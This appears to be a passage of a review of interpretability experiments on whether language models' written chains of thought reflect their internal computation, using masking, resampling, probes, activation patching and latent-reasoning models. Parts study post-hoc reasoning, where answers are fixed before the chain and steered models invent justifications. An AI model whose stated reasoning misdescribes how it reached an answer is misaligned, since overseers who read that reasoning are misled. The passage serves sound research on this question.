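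In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first answered 5 × 4 = 20. This is wrong, because 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero of the first digit doesn't count. The model then expressed doubt (sentence 12, counting from zero), decided to convert the number to decimal (sentence 13), got 419,430 (sentence 32) and used this to get the answer 19 (sentence 43). It then confirmed the conversion (sentence 59) and explained that leading zeros caused the discrepancy (sentence 66).

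Suppressing sentence 32 markedly affected sentence 59, where the model confirms the decimal value, and suppressing sentence 12 markedly affected sentences 43 and 66. These links make sense, and closeness can't explain them, since the linked sentences are 27 to 54 sentences apart. But the researchers could read the chain's text when they picked these links from a table of thousands of pairs, all from a single chain. In a table that large, some of the strongest effects are likely to look meaningful.

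Bogdan and colleagues checked suppression more systematically by comparing it with resampling. To measure the effect of sentence 12 on sentence 43, they compared how often a sentence with the same meaning as sentence 43 appeared after the original sentence 12 and after a different one. The model runs normally during resampling, so any agreement between the two methods is evidence that masking measures real effects.

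The agreement between the two measures was modest. Bogdan and colleagues compared how they ranked the same pairs of sentences using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical. The correlation averaged 0.20 and was positive for 19 of the 20 chains. For sentences fewer than five apart, it was 0.34. One ranking therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other (0.20 squared), or 12% for nearby sentences. Bogdan and colleagues consider the correlations substantial because resampling is noisy and also picks up indirect effects, which suppression is meant to leave out. They repeated the resampling experiments on a second model, but not the suppression experiments.

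### Why calculations can seem both important and unimportant

Whether a sentence counts as important depends on the test. An older method stops the model after a sentence and forces it to answer immediately. Bogdan and colleagues did this 100 times before and after each sentence and measured how much the distribution of answers changed. Sentences with calculations changed it most. When the researchers instead let the model continue, with either the original sentence or a different one in its place, calculations had much less effect, and plans and expressions of doubt mattered more.

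The two results are consistent because a plan usually determines the calculations that follow it. Once the model has planned to convert 66666 to decimal, it will eventually calculate 6 × 65,536, even if it writes something else first. A model that has to answer immediately can't do the multiplication in a later sentence, so its answer depends on which results are already written.

Suppose a model gives the right answer 5% of the time if forced to answer just before a decisive calculation, and 80% of the time if forced to answer just after it. If the model can continue instead, it ends up right 60% of the time with the calculation and 58% of the time with another sentence in its place. If all wrong answers count as one outcome, the divergence between the two answer distributions is 1.34 nats when the model is forced to answer and less than 0.001 nats when it can continue.

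Sentence 13, the decision to convert to decimal, shows the opposite pattern. It contains no result, so it can't help a model that has to answer immediately, but it had the largest effect of any sentence in the chain when the model was free to continue. Bogdan and colleagues print five replacements for it. Two led to the right answer, and one of those two also proposed converting to decimal.

The low scores for calculations are also less reliable than the scores for plans. The researchers count only replacements that differ in meaning from the original sentence, and when that sentence is a calculation, the model tends to write the same one again. They acknowledge that the estimate becomes very noisy when fewer than about ten of the 100 replacements differ.

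Suppression, by contrast, measures how much the existing later text depends on attention to the sentence. Masking a calculation can have a large effect even if the model would have done it anyway, because the next line contains its result. A low score under resampling is therefore not evidence that the model does not use the number after writing it.

### Nearby sentences

Masking a sentence nearly always changes the one after it, if only because neighbouring sentences share a topic and wording. Masking scores may therefore reflect how close two sentences are more than whether one depends on the other. In *ReasoningFlow*, the scores predicted labelled links between steps no better than choosing the nearest earlier steps. This held for QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B, on AIME problems and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

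A person then checked 30 pairs that had extremely high masking scores but no link in the graph. In seven of them, a link was missing from the annotation. In the other 23, the steps were unconnected or connected only distantly, through other steps. *ReasoningFlow* concludes that the dependencies measured inside a model do not match the structure of the text.

Part of the mismatch may come from the labels and the measure. Many of the links don't involve passing on a value, such as those from a plan to its execution or from a statement to an expression of doubt about it. Google's Gemini models labeled most of the links. On chains that people had also annotated, the best model's links agreed only moderately with theirs (an F1 score of 0.65, where 1 is perfect). Averaging the masking scores can also hide an effect on a single digit. And because each step has only one or two incoming links, often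 from the steps just before it, choosing the nearest steps is a strong baseline.

The result still weakens the case for masking scores as a map of reasoning, and distance may also explain some of their agreement with resampling. If both measures are higher for neighbouring sentences, they will correlate even if they have nothing else in common. The correlation was higher among sentences fewer than five apart, where distances vary less, which suggests that distance is not the only cause. Bogdan and colleagues suggest it was also higher there because resampling is more likely to reflect direct effects at short range. They could remove the influence of distance by calculating the correlation separately for sentences one apart, two apart and so on.

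With arithmetic, a researcher can also change how far apart two steps are without changing whether one depends on the other. Suppose a chain contains "B = 5" and "C = 7", followed by "A = 1 + 5", where the 5 is the value of B. The researcher can test the chain with "B = 5" first and then with "C = 7" first. Masking the nearer line should do more damage in both versions if only distance matters, while masking "B = 5" should do more damage in both if the model needs B.

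### Inputs unlike the training data

Bogdan and colleagues address the concern that models never encounter such masks in training by comparing the masking results with resampling, which doesn't depend on how well the model works with masks. But with a correlation of 0.20, the masks could still be disturbing the model a good deal.

The results for DeepSeek R1 1.5B on GSM8K suggest that masking disrupts the model's grasp of the format as well as its access to the numbers. This model is based on a Qwen model and reads numbers one digit at a time. If it had lost access to the numbers but could still tell that a digit came next, its entropy could not exceed that of ten equally likely digits, which is 2.30 nats or 3.32 bits. With the mathematics masked, its average entropy was 3.58, which is above the limit in either unit, so the model must have given considerable probability to tokens that are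 not digits.

However, masking a lot of text does not always change a model's answer. When Saha and colleagues masked everything except the mathematics in GSM8K solutions, Qwen 3 32B changed its answer in only 0.7% of cases and DeepSeek R1 70B in 0.9%. General disturbance from masking therefore can't explain why these models changed 39.0% and 84.5% of their answers, respectively, when the mathematics was masked. Gemma 3 1B changed its answer in 69.8% of cases even when all the mathematics was visible, so its 85.5% with the mathematics masked is weak evidence that it uses the numbers.

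Another way to deal with unfamiliar inputs is to change the text instead of the attention. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) deletes one step from a chain and has the model generate a later target step again. If the new version clearly differs in meaning from the old one, the target depended on the deleted step. The method rates how similar the two versions are and ignores unclear cases in the middle of the scale. It also leaves out the step immediately before the target to reduce the influence of close neighbours.

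Deleting a step causes different problems from masking it. The deleted result often appears again in later steps, and the model may fill the gap. If deleting "B = 5", masking it and changing it to "B = 6" all affect the same later digit, the effect is unlikely to be an artefact of any one method. Changing the number gives the most specific prediction, since the model should then write "A = 1 + 6".

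### What to mask for comparison

The experiments with GSM8K, MATH500 and AIME do not include the most obvious control, masking an equal number of other tokens of the same kind. The random paths don't serve as this control, because the researchers compared their probabilities but did not mask them. Masking the words doesn't either, because it removes a different kind of text.

A closer control would mask numbers that the solution doesn't need. GSM8K solutions rarely contain such numbers, but a researcher could add a line about the price of the dumplings to o3's solution, matched in length and distance to the line with the 18. The researcher could then compare the damage from masking each line.

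Sentence length is a particular concern in the long chains, because Bogdan and colleagues' averaging doesn't adjust for the length of the masked sentence. In the hexadecimal chain, sentence 1 has three words ("Hmm, let's see."), while sentence 12, which has strong links to sentences 43 and 66, has 30. Some of sentence 12's influence may therefore be due to its length. Masking 30 words from neighbouring sentences would show how much.

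*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) controls for position by randomly shuffling the sentences of a chain. It measures the attention from the final answer token to the chain before and after the shuffle, and treats the difference as the part that depends on content. Attention weights don't establish that the model uses the text, but the same control would work with masks. If masking the tenth sentence did equal damage whichever sentence was there, the effect would come from the position.

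### What the written step leaves out

Suppose an experiment passes all these checks: masking "B = 5" makes the 5 in "A = 1 + 5" much harder to predict, a matched control has no such effect, and changing the line to "B = 6" makes the model write a 6. The model then uses the text of the earlier step when it writes the later one, which neither a probe nor the logit lens can establish on its own.

The text may still misdescribe how the model got the 5. For example, Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August by computing 6 + 8 = 14 and converting 14 to February, but it might write that it counted forward month by month. If a later line needs the result, masking the word "February" would disrupt that line even though the written account of the counting was wrong. Masking tests what happens after the model writes a step, but doesn't show how the model produced it.

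The model may also do part of the work without writing it down. To write "A = 1 + 5", it has to select B rather than another variable and recall its value, but the chain mentions neither operation. A strong effect from one step also doesn't mean that the other steps matter. In its classification of tasks, *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* uses the term "scaffolding" for chains that raise accuracy by more than 20 percentage points although few of their steps are individually necessary. Masking one step at a time could entirely miss the benefit of such a chain.

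A step can also affect later text without affecting the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tracked the probability of the final answer at the end of each step in several families of reasoning models. The probability typically jumped to a high, stable level well before the end of the reasoning chain, often within a single step. Stopping at that point shortened chains by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. In the steps after the jump, a model may still check its sums and refer back to earlier results. Masking those results would then make the checks harder to predict, even though the answer no longer depends on them.

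## When does a result appear in a written chain, and which occurrence does the model rely on?

Given the question "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3. What is A?", a model could work out that B is 5 while it reads the question, or only when it has to write the 5 in its chain of thought. Once it has written "B = 5" and "A = 1 + 5", it could take the value from either occurrence or add 2 and 3 again. Probes at every token position can show when the value becomes decodable, and activation patching can show which occurrence the model relies on.

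### Chained equations at five levels

Researchers tried both on nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Yi, Llama 3 and Mistral families. The questions used single digits and were split into five levels.

| Level | Example | Additions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A = 1 + B, B = 2; A = ? | 1 |
| 2 | A = 2 + 3, B = 1 + A; B = ? | 2 |
| 3 | A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ? | 2 |
| 4 | A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, C = 4 + 5; A = ? | 2 |
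| 5 | A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2; A = ? | 3 |

At Level 2, a model can calculate in reading order. At Level 3, "A = 1 + B" appears before any information about B. Level 4 adds a distractor, C, which doesn't affect the answer.

Worked examples in the prompt showed the models how to write the chain. For Level 3, it has six lines:

- A = 1 + B
- B = 2 + 3
- B = 5
- A = 1 + B
- A = 1 + 5
- A = 6

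All the models wrote nearly all the chains correctly except the smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, which got 93% right at Level 3 and 38% at Level 5.

The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each variable at each layer and token position. Each probe had 10,000 training questions and 2,000 test questions. A value counts as decoded from the first position $t$ at which the best layer's probe reaches 90% accuracy:

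$$t^*(v) = \min\big\{\, t : \max_l \,\mathrm{acc}(t, l, v) \ge 0.9 \,\big\}$$

Choosing the best of many layers inflates the probe's accuracy by chance, but only by a percentage point or two with 2,000 test questions. Thresholds of 85% and 95% mostly gave the same lines.

### Before and during the chain

The next table gives the best probe accuracy anywhere in the prompt for five of the models at Level 3. During the chain, accuracy reached 100% for both variables in all five.

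| Model | B, the sub-answer | A, the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.5% | 17.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.4% | 17.8% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 37.4% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.6% | 26.0% |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 28.9% | 17.8% |

The probes' accuracy on the final answer was exactly 17.8% for five of the nine models, which is probably the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. So for most models, the probes found no sign of the final answer before the chain began. They sometimes found B, mainly around the equation "B = 2 + 3" in the question.

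The 100% during the chain is limited evidence because it covers every position, including the one where the model has just written the value, and a state at the token 5 is bound to encode a 5. The timing is more informative. In Qwen2.5-7B, B crossed the threshold in the line "B = 5", just before the 5, and A crossed it only in the last line. The other eight models reached 90% in the same two lines.

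The probes' low accuracy for B in the question is fairly good evidence that the models had usually not finished the addition there. If the probe had added the digits itself or memorised the sums, its accuracy would have been higher, but in Qwen2.5-7B it stayed near 50%. The probes could still have missed a signal that was faint or that a linear probe can't read.

At Level 4, probes for the distractor, C, did not reach the threshold in any model. In Qwen2.5-7B, their best accuracy was 43.7% in the question and 23.7% during the chain. Probes for B had similar accuracy in the question, at 47.7%, although only B was needed. In Qwen2.5-32B, the figures were 62.8% for B and 64.4% for C. The models seem to start every sum as they read it, whether or not they will need it, and to finish only the sums they write out.

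The researchers also looked at wrong answers from Llama 3.2 3B at Level 3. In one, B was 4, but the model wrote 0. In this and other failures, the probe had often returned the correct value at an earlier position. They suspect the model confuses computed digits with digits from the question because it stores them in neighbouring directions, but they did not test this.

### Patching one equation at a time

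A value that a probe can read just before the model writes it might come from several places in the text. To find the source, the researchers patched hidden states between Level 3 questions with different numbers, mainly in Qwen2.5-7B. Here is one such pair:

| | Run to be patched | Source of the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A = 2 + B, B = 1 + 3 | A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 4 |
| Line 2 of the chain | B = 1 + 3 | B = 2 + 4 |
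| Line 3 | B = 4 | B = 6 |
| Line 5 | A = 2 + 4 | A = 1 + 6 |
| Line 6 | A = 6 | A = 7 |

Each patch replaced all the states of one equation in a block of four layers and left the rest of the text unchanged. The model then wrote a single token, and the patch succeeded if that token was correct for the source question. The test set had 2,000 cases.

When the researchers patched line 2 of the chain, "B = 1 + 3", with the states from "B = 2 + 4", the model tended to write "B = 6" instead of "B = 4". Patching the same equation in the question had almost no effect.

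The 4 in "A = 2 + 4" depends on the equation "B = 4". Patching that equation with the states of "B = 6" again leads to a 6. Patching either copy of "B = 1 + 3" hardly changes anything, so the model does not seem to add 1 and 3 a second time. It uses the stored result, even when that result no longer matches the sum in the line above.

The model relies on "A = 2 + 4" to produce the final 6. Replacing that line's states with those from "A = 1 + 6" changes the answer to 7.

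Patches generally worked only in the equation that the model was writing or in the most recent earlier equation that contained the information needed. The researchers call this a recency bias. It held broadly across the models, but the question's influence varied. Patching the question had the least effect on B in the Qwen models other than Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In the other families, it had a weak effect.

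The design accounts for part of the pattern because, as with masking, the fixed text leaves a second copy of the value in place. When the researchers patch "B = 4" and look at the final answer, the model can still read the old 4 in "A = 2 + 4".

The two copies of "B = 1 + 3" provide a fairer comparison, since both are in the text when the model writes the 4. But they differ in more than distance, because one is in the question and the other is in the chain, in the format of the worked examples. A model that always looked up sums in its own chain would give the same result as one that always used the nearest copy. Writing the equation twice within the chain, with other lines in between, would distinguish these two behaviors.

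### Is the chain faithful?

The researchers conclude that models compute answers "on the fly" and that the chains faithfully reflect the computation. Their patching results support a narrower claim, that each new value depends causally on the written lines before it. Masking experiments also support this claim, but patching lets researchers make a more specific prediction about which digit should appear.

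These experiments don't establish whether the chain describes everything the model does. The worked examples prescribed the chain line by line, and the chain contains every value the answer requires. In such a format, copying the latest value and doing one small sum is the easiest way to continue. Free-form solutions leave out steps, repeat themselves and take detours, and the experiments don't test how a model handles that.

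The fixed text also hides the question's influence. In normal use, the model copies "B = 1 + 3" from the question into its chain, and everything after that depends on the copy. The patches show that the model no longer uses the question directly once it has the copy, but the question still affects the answer through that copy.

The models also depend on the chain less than the patching results might suggest. Qwen2.5-7B answered a two-step question correctly 77.8% of the time without intermediate steps, compared with 99.5% when it wrote only the two results, "B = 5" and "A = 6". Without steps, the best probe for A reached 40.8% in the question and 80.7% in the output. So the model can do both additions without writing the first, but it mostly reaches the answer only when producing the output.

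### Answers fixed before the chain begins

Models can often answer questions that need no calculation before they write any steps. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no question. The models judged whether a statement about history contains an anachronism, whether a social interaction is acceptable, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

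The probe reads the residual stream at the colon of "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the chain. Its direction is the difference between two average states,

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

where $\mu_{\text{yes}}$ is the average over training questions that the model went on to answer with yes. A new question's score is the cosine of the angle between its state and $w$. The accuracy measure, AUC, is the chance that a random "yes" question scores higher than a random "no" question, so guessing gives 0.5. The table averages the results over the five models.

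| Task | AUC before the chain | Gain in accuracy from the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.996 | 1.2 points |
| Social judgements | 0.996 | −0.2 points |
| Sport | 0.910 | 9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | 9.7 points |

Cox and colleagues take the low value for logical deduction as a sign that the models work out these answers during the chain. Arithmetic is more like logical deduction than like the other three tasks, so the result fits the equation experiments. The table only partly supports their reading, because the chain helped almost as much with sport as with logical deduction, even though the answers on sport were much easier to decode in advance.

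Differences between the models also complicate the interpretation of AUC. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from the chain (24 points) and had the highest AUC (0.878), while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest AUC (0.688). Since the chain didn't help Gemma 2 2B, its low AUC can't mean that it found the answer there. More likely, it was poor at the task and its answers were partly guesses.

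An answer that a probe can read in advance may still change if the written chain contradicts it. Cox and colleagues took 50 correct responses for each model and task and replaced the chain with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed. But when they inserted a chain with a mistake that implied the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers on the anachronisms task. On that task, writing a chain hardly raised average accuracy, and the probe could read the answer almost perfectly in advance.

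To test whether $w$ causally affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added multiples of it to the model's states while the model wrote. This often flipped correct answers, and in every comparison it did so more often than adding a random perpendicular vector of the same length. The chains changed to support the new answers. In one example, the model justified its new answer by claiming that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

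However, they added $w$ at every token after the prompt, not at the colon where the probe had read it, so the change directly affected each step and the final answer. This shows that the direction can control the answer, but a model that hadn't committed to an answer in advance might react the same way. Changing only the state at the colon would better test whether that state determines the answer.

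### A value about to be written

A probe inside the chain may detect the final answer only because the model is about to write it, since the hidden state just before a word has to encode that word. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) separated the next name from the final answer by using puzzles in which the model weighs several named candidates. They read the hidden state just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, and before it had named the right one, and trained one probe for the next name and another for the final answer.

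In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next name was right 96.6% of the time, against 23.4% by chance. The probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% by chance. In Llama 3.1 8B, the next-name probe was right 86.7% of the time and the final-answer probe 24.0%. All of these runs ended with the correct answer.

Han and colleagues also probed for the final answer around its first mention in the conclusion. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe's accuracy was 18.2% sixteen tokens before the mention, 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before, but it was back down to 38.9% two tokens after. The peak alone doesn't show whether the model had just arrived at the answer or had represented it for some time.

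The same doubt applies to the probe for B in the equation experiments. It succeeds in the line "B = 5" just before the 5, where the intermediate result and the next token are the same. The model has certainly computed B by then, since it writes the value next, but we can't tell from the probe whether the state holds B as the value of a variable or just as the next token. The line "A = 1 + 5" is more useful because the next value is B's, while the final answer is 6. The probe for A did not reach 90% in that line, so the equations follow the pattern of the puzzles.

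The order was reversed on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Han and colleagues let Qwen3-8B reason at length and used a probe that reads the whole chain up to a given point. The probe could decode both targets, but it did better on the final answer by about 40 percentage points, after allowing for chance. The model, task, positions and probe had all changed, so Han and colleagues can't say which change reversed the order. An attempt to compare the settings directly failed because the probe for the next name did not train reliably.

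### Moving a state into a run without steps

The equation experiments patched states between chains of the same form. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* instead moves single states from a chain into a run where the model has been told to give only the answer. Both runs use the same question, taken from the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K. The patched state replaces the one at the last token of the prompt, in the same layer, and the model then continues generating from there.

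Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of the problems with a chain and 8.7% without one. Qwen 2.5 7B solved 89.2% and 19.8%. Patching recovered the correct answer for 99.5% of the problems in Llama and 99.7% in Qwen, but a problem counts as solved if any one patch works. The experiment patches every token of the chain at every second layer, which means about 2,400 patches for a 150-token chain in Llama. If each patch had an independent 0.2% chance of producing the correct answer, at least one would work in 99% of problems.

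The share of individual patches that worked is more useful:

| Source of the patched state | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs | 41.8% | 47.4% |
| People and things in the problem | 36.1% | 39.6% |
| Results of calculations | 19.2% | 11.9% |
| Operands | 13.2% | 11.5% |
| Early layers | 19.6% | 24.9% |
| Middle layers | 31.4% | 27.9% |
| Late layers | 30.0% | 33.8% |
| First quarter of the chain | 33.6% | 36.0% |
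| Last quarter of the chain | 22.0% | 23.2% |

Oddly, the word "eats" is a better source than the 13 in "16 − 3 = 13", and states from the start of a chain do better than those from the end, when the model has nearly finished. The paper takes this to mean that words hold richer information for solving the task than mathematical symbols do.

Another possible explanation is that the patches help by making Llama write out steps again, which many did even though the prompt asked for the answer alone. Llama was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote a full chain, 51.8% when it wrote only equations, and 10.8% when it gave only a final answer, hardly more than the 8.7% without any patch. States from verbs led to a full chain in 30.4% of cases, whereas states from numbers mostly led to a bare answer.

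A successful patch may often work by switching the model back to step-by-step writing, after which it solves the problem again from the question. More text usually follows a verb in the middle of a sentence than a number after an equals sign. States from early in the chain also depended on the model having room to write. When the model could write at length, a single combination of layer and relative position in the first quarter recovered at least 71% of the problems, while the best combination in any later quarter recovered at most 24%. When the model could write fewer than 25 tokens, the last quarter did best, but only after a search over at least 50 combinations.

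The random-direction control does not rule this explanation out. For 100 problems, the researchers took about 65,000 patches that had worked in Llama and turned them towards a random direction. 67.0% still worked at a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the original state, and 20.7% still worked when the direction was completely random. The content of the state therefore matters, but that content could be "continue with the explanation" rather than anything about this problem. Patching in a state from a different problem's chain would help to decide, because if it worked as often, the solution could not have come from the patched state.

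Llama's written chain led to a wrong answer in 211 problems. In all but six of them, at least one patch produced the right answer, but in the typical failed chain only 8.1% of patches worked. The average was 12.6%, so a patch picked at random would repair about one failure in eight. Finding a patch that works requires knowing the right answer.

One of these problems asks how many grams of chips someone can eat with 200 calories left, if a 300-gram bag holds five servings of 250 calories each. The original chain correctly found that this is 0.8 servings, but then multiplied by the weight of the whole bag and got 240 grams. After a patch from the word "each" in layer 3, the model wrote a new chain that again found 0.8 servings, but this time divided the 300 grams by five to get the weight of one serving, which led to the correct answer of 48 grams. The state at "each" may have already encoded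 the right answer, but this result can't distinguish that from the model solving the problem correctly on a second attempt.

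## Where are intermediate results held when no steps are written?

To answer "2 + 3 * 3 =" with 11, a model has to multiply before it adds. If it answers immediately, it has to do both operations in one forward pass and never writes the intermediate result, 9. Some models run extra passes before they answer, but they carry vectors from one pass to the next instead of writing words. In both cases, researchers can look for the 9 only in the hidden states.

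### A product that never reaches the page

*Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* searched for intermediate results in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B. Each prompt combined three numbers from 1 to 9 using one multiplication or division and one addition or subtraction, and some prompts had brackets. The researchers kept only the 4,401 of 8,547 prompts for which the model's top prediction was right.

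The intermediate result was visible with the logit lens in 2,799 of the 4,401 prompts (63.6%), between layers 16 and 27 and most often around layers 18 and 19. In the layer where it first appeared, it ranked first after the MLP but not after attention. This fits the findings in larger Llama models, where attention delivers the operands and an MLP combines them.

It is unclear whether the search counted a number only when it was the top token, as described in the results, or anywhere in the top ten, as described in the method. The top-ten rule would allow more chance matches, and the study reports no search for a wrong number to measure how often they occur. Some intermediate results also equal a number in the prompt. In "2 + 3 * 1 =", the product is 3, so a lens that shows only the operand 3 would count as having found the product.

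A linear probe gave a very different picture. It predicted the size of the intermediate result well from layer 1 onwards, some fifteen layers before the lens found anything. The model may have computed the 9 that early and kept it in a form the lens can't read. But the probe may also have estimated the product from the two operands. For numbers from 1 to 9, the formula

$$ab \approx 5a + 5b - 25$$

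accounts for 88% of the variance in the product if all pairs are equally common. It gives 50 for 8 × 7 and 5 for 3 × 3, so it is often wrong about the exact value, but it would still earn a regression a high score. When the first operation is an addition, as in "(2 + 3) * 3 =", a regression on the two operands is exact. A good control would be to predict a product that the expression doesn't call for, such as 3 × 3 in this last example.

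The evidence that the model computed the result is stronger when both methods find it, as they often do from layer 16 onwards, because the lens wasn't trained on products and can't do the multiplication itself. In the other 1,602 prompts, the lens didn't find the result although the model answered correctly. The model may have held the result in another form or reached the answer without it.

Neither reading shows that the model uses the 9. The researchers switched off the attention output of one layer at a time. Without attention in layer 0, the model got 95.7% of the prompts wrong, while switching off any layer after 19 had little effect. Switching off attention also made the intermediate result appear less often in the logit lens. The text lists layers 5, 11 and 19 as the most important for this second effect, but a figure caption lists 9, 13 and 19. Because a layer's attention carries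 much more than one product, the answer and the intermediate result could disappear for separate reasons. A more direct test would replace the intermediate 9 with an 8 and check whether the answer drops to 10.

In the same study, a linear classifier also identified which operation comes first from the layer 0 states at the operators, with 100% accuracy on unseen prompts. This is surprising because "2 * 3 + 4" and "2 * (3 + 4)" are identical up to the multiplication sign. A position can't attend to later tokens, so the state at that sign should be the same in both, even though the multiplication comes first in one and second in the other. The classifier may have used a narrower set of prompts or the states at both operators together, or the tokeniser may have merged the sign with the bracket after it.

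In a final experiment, the researchers swapped individual entries between the states of the two operators. In "3 + 4 * 5 =", they looked for entries whose swap favoured 35, the result of adding first, over the correct 23. Swapping a few such entries changed the top prediction in several prompts. Exchanging the operators completely would give 3 * 4 + 5 = 17, so the model did not simply confuse the two signs. However, the researchers chose these entries because swapping them raised the score of 35, and they report neither a success rate nor a comparison with another wrong number.

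### Reasoning in vectors

A latent chain of thought replaces written steps with vectors. At the end of the question, the model doesn't choose a token but feeds its final hidden state back in directly:

$$e_{t+1} = g(h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the last layer's hidden state at one position, $e_{t+1}$ is the input to the first layer at the next position, and $g$ either leaves the vector unchanged or is a small trained network. Researchers call the positions that receive these vectors "latent thought positions". After a fixed number of them, often six, the model resumes writing tokens.

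A latent thought, like a written step, feeds a result from a late layer into the first layer of the next pass. It can also carry more information than a token, which conveys only one choice from the vocabulary.

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) studies models trained with a method called CODI, in which the same network learns to solve each problem both with written steps and with latent thoughts only. Training also pulls the network's hidden state just before the answer when it uses latent thoughts towards its hidden state at the same point when it writes the steps.

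Their main model had three layers, two attention heads per layer and six latent thought positions. Each problem was a list of numbers $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ with the rule

$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = (s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1) \bmod 50$$

For the list 6, 9, 4, the first step gives 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which becomes 5, and the second gives 5 × 4 + 1 = 21. The model has to output 21, and 5 is the intermediate result.

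The logit lens and a linear probe both found this result at all six latent positions. The lens gave it an average probability of 0.36 to 0.71, depending on the position, and the probe was almost always right. The last number of the list, 4 in the example, was not readable at those positions. It went directly to the position that produces the answer, where the model combined it with the intermediate result.

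### Which position does the answer depend on?

To find out where the answer position gets the intermediate result, Liang and Pan masked its attention in every layer and head. They used only problems that the model solved without a mask. When the answer position could not attend to any of the six latent positions or to the two markers around them, accuracy fell to 3.8%, about the level of guessing. The answer position could still attend to the numbers in the list, so it can't do both steps by itself.

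They then made these eight positions visible again, one at a time. In a separate experiment, they replaced the state at one position with the state from another problem that had the same last number but a different intermediate result. They counted how often the model then gave the other problem's answer.

| Position | Accuracy when only this one is visible | Other problem's answer after replacing the state |
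|---|---|---|
| Marker before the thoughts | 4.9% | 90.1% |
| Thought 1 | 87% | 80.1% |
| Thought 2 | 97% | 71.5% |
| Thought 3 | 94% | – |
| Thought 4 | 80% | – |
| Thought 5 | 47% | 0.5% |
| Thought 6 | 28% | 0% |
| Marker after the thoughts | 4% | 0% |

The masking results show that the model keeps several usable copies of its intermediate results. Thought 2 alone is enough for 97% of the problems and thought 3 alone for 94%, so at least 91% can be solved from either one alone. Therefore, no single thought is likely to be necessary, although Liang and Pan don't report what happens when they hide just one.

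The answer position can't use the first marker directly, yet replacing the marker's state changes the answer nine times out of ten. Both findings make sense if the model computes the intermediate result at the marker, before the first latent thought, and the latent thoughts then carry it forward in a form the answer position can use. The probe could already decode the intermediate result at the marker after the second layer. So on these short problems, the latent thoughts seem to store the intermediate result more than they compute it.

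The late thoughts show the opposite pattern. A probe can read the result from thought 6, but replacing that state never switches the model's answer to the other problem's answer. By then, thoughts 1 to 5 hold the old value, and the answer position can read it from them. Replacing thought 1 has a large effect partly because the model computes all the later thoughts from it. The replacement experiment therefore measures how many copies a change reaches as well as how much the model relies on each position. At thought 3, where about half the answers change, the old and new values probably compete.

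### Longer lists and lost results

In three-step problems, Liang and Pan found both intermediate results in the latent positions of most of their models. In problems with four to 31 steps, they could usually decode only the last one or two intermediate results, even when they gave the model up to 20 latent positions.

When the modulus is 50, the answer often depends mainly on the last few numbers in the list, because many multiplications lose information about earlier results. For example, multiplying by 10 turns both 3 and 8 into 30, so the model does not need to distinguish them to get the right answer. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 share a factor with 50 and lose information in this way. With a prime modulus such as 41, no multiplication merges two values, so the whole list matters.

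On lists of up to 32 numbers, the CODI model answered 44.0% of the problems correctly with modulus 50 and 91.1% with 48, but only 8.7% with 41. A model that wrote out its steps got 100% in all three cases. With modulus 41, the last intermediate result was also no longer visible through the lens, which is unsurprising because the model had hardly learned the task. A model that solved lists of one or two numbers and guessed on the rest would score about 8.5% if all list lengths were equally common in the test.

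Liang and Pan also trained a model of the same size without written steps or latent thoughts. On problems with five steps, the lens found each intermediate result at the position of the next number in the list. So a model that answers at once can hold partial results at positions within the question. But this arrangement was fragile, and in a version with five layers the lens found hardly any intermediate results.

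### Models that should not show the pattern

The lists above have exactly one correct intermediate result at each step, and the networks are tiny. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) studied latent thoughts on GSM8K word problems in versions of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and Llama 3.2 1B. They trained models with CODI and with Coconut, which starts with fully written steps and replaces them with latent thoughts in stages.

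Earlier researchers found intermediate results in latent thoughts and took them as signs of a hidden scratchpad. Aswal and colleagues tested this interpretation by looking for intermediate results in models that lack part of the supposed mechanism.

- The pause model follows Coconut's stages but has fixed, learned vectors at the thought positions, so nothing feeds back from one thought to the next.
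- The mixed Coconut model keeps the feedback but takes 30% of its training examples from stages other than the current one.
- Two further models have no latent training. One learned to write its steps and the other had no training on the task. Both receive thought positions only for the test.

At each thought position, the researchers applied the output layer to the last layer's state and checked whether the decoded tokens included a number from the written solution. They also measured accuracy before and after removing the thoughts.

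| Model | GPT-2: states that match | GPT-2: accuracy with / without thoughts | Llama: states that match | Llama: accuracy with / without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on the task | 0.4% | 1.4% / – | 30.7% | 7.7% / – |
| Written steps | 28.2% | 41.9% / – | 27.4% | 53.3% / – |
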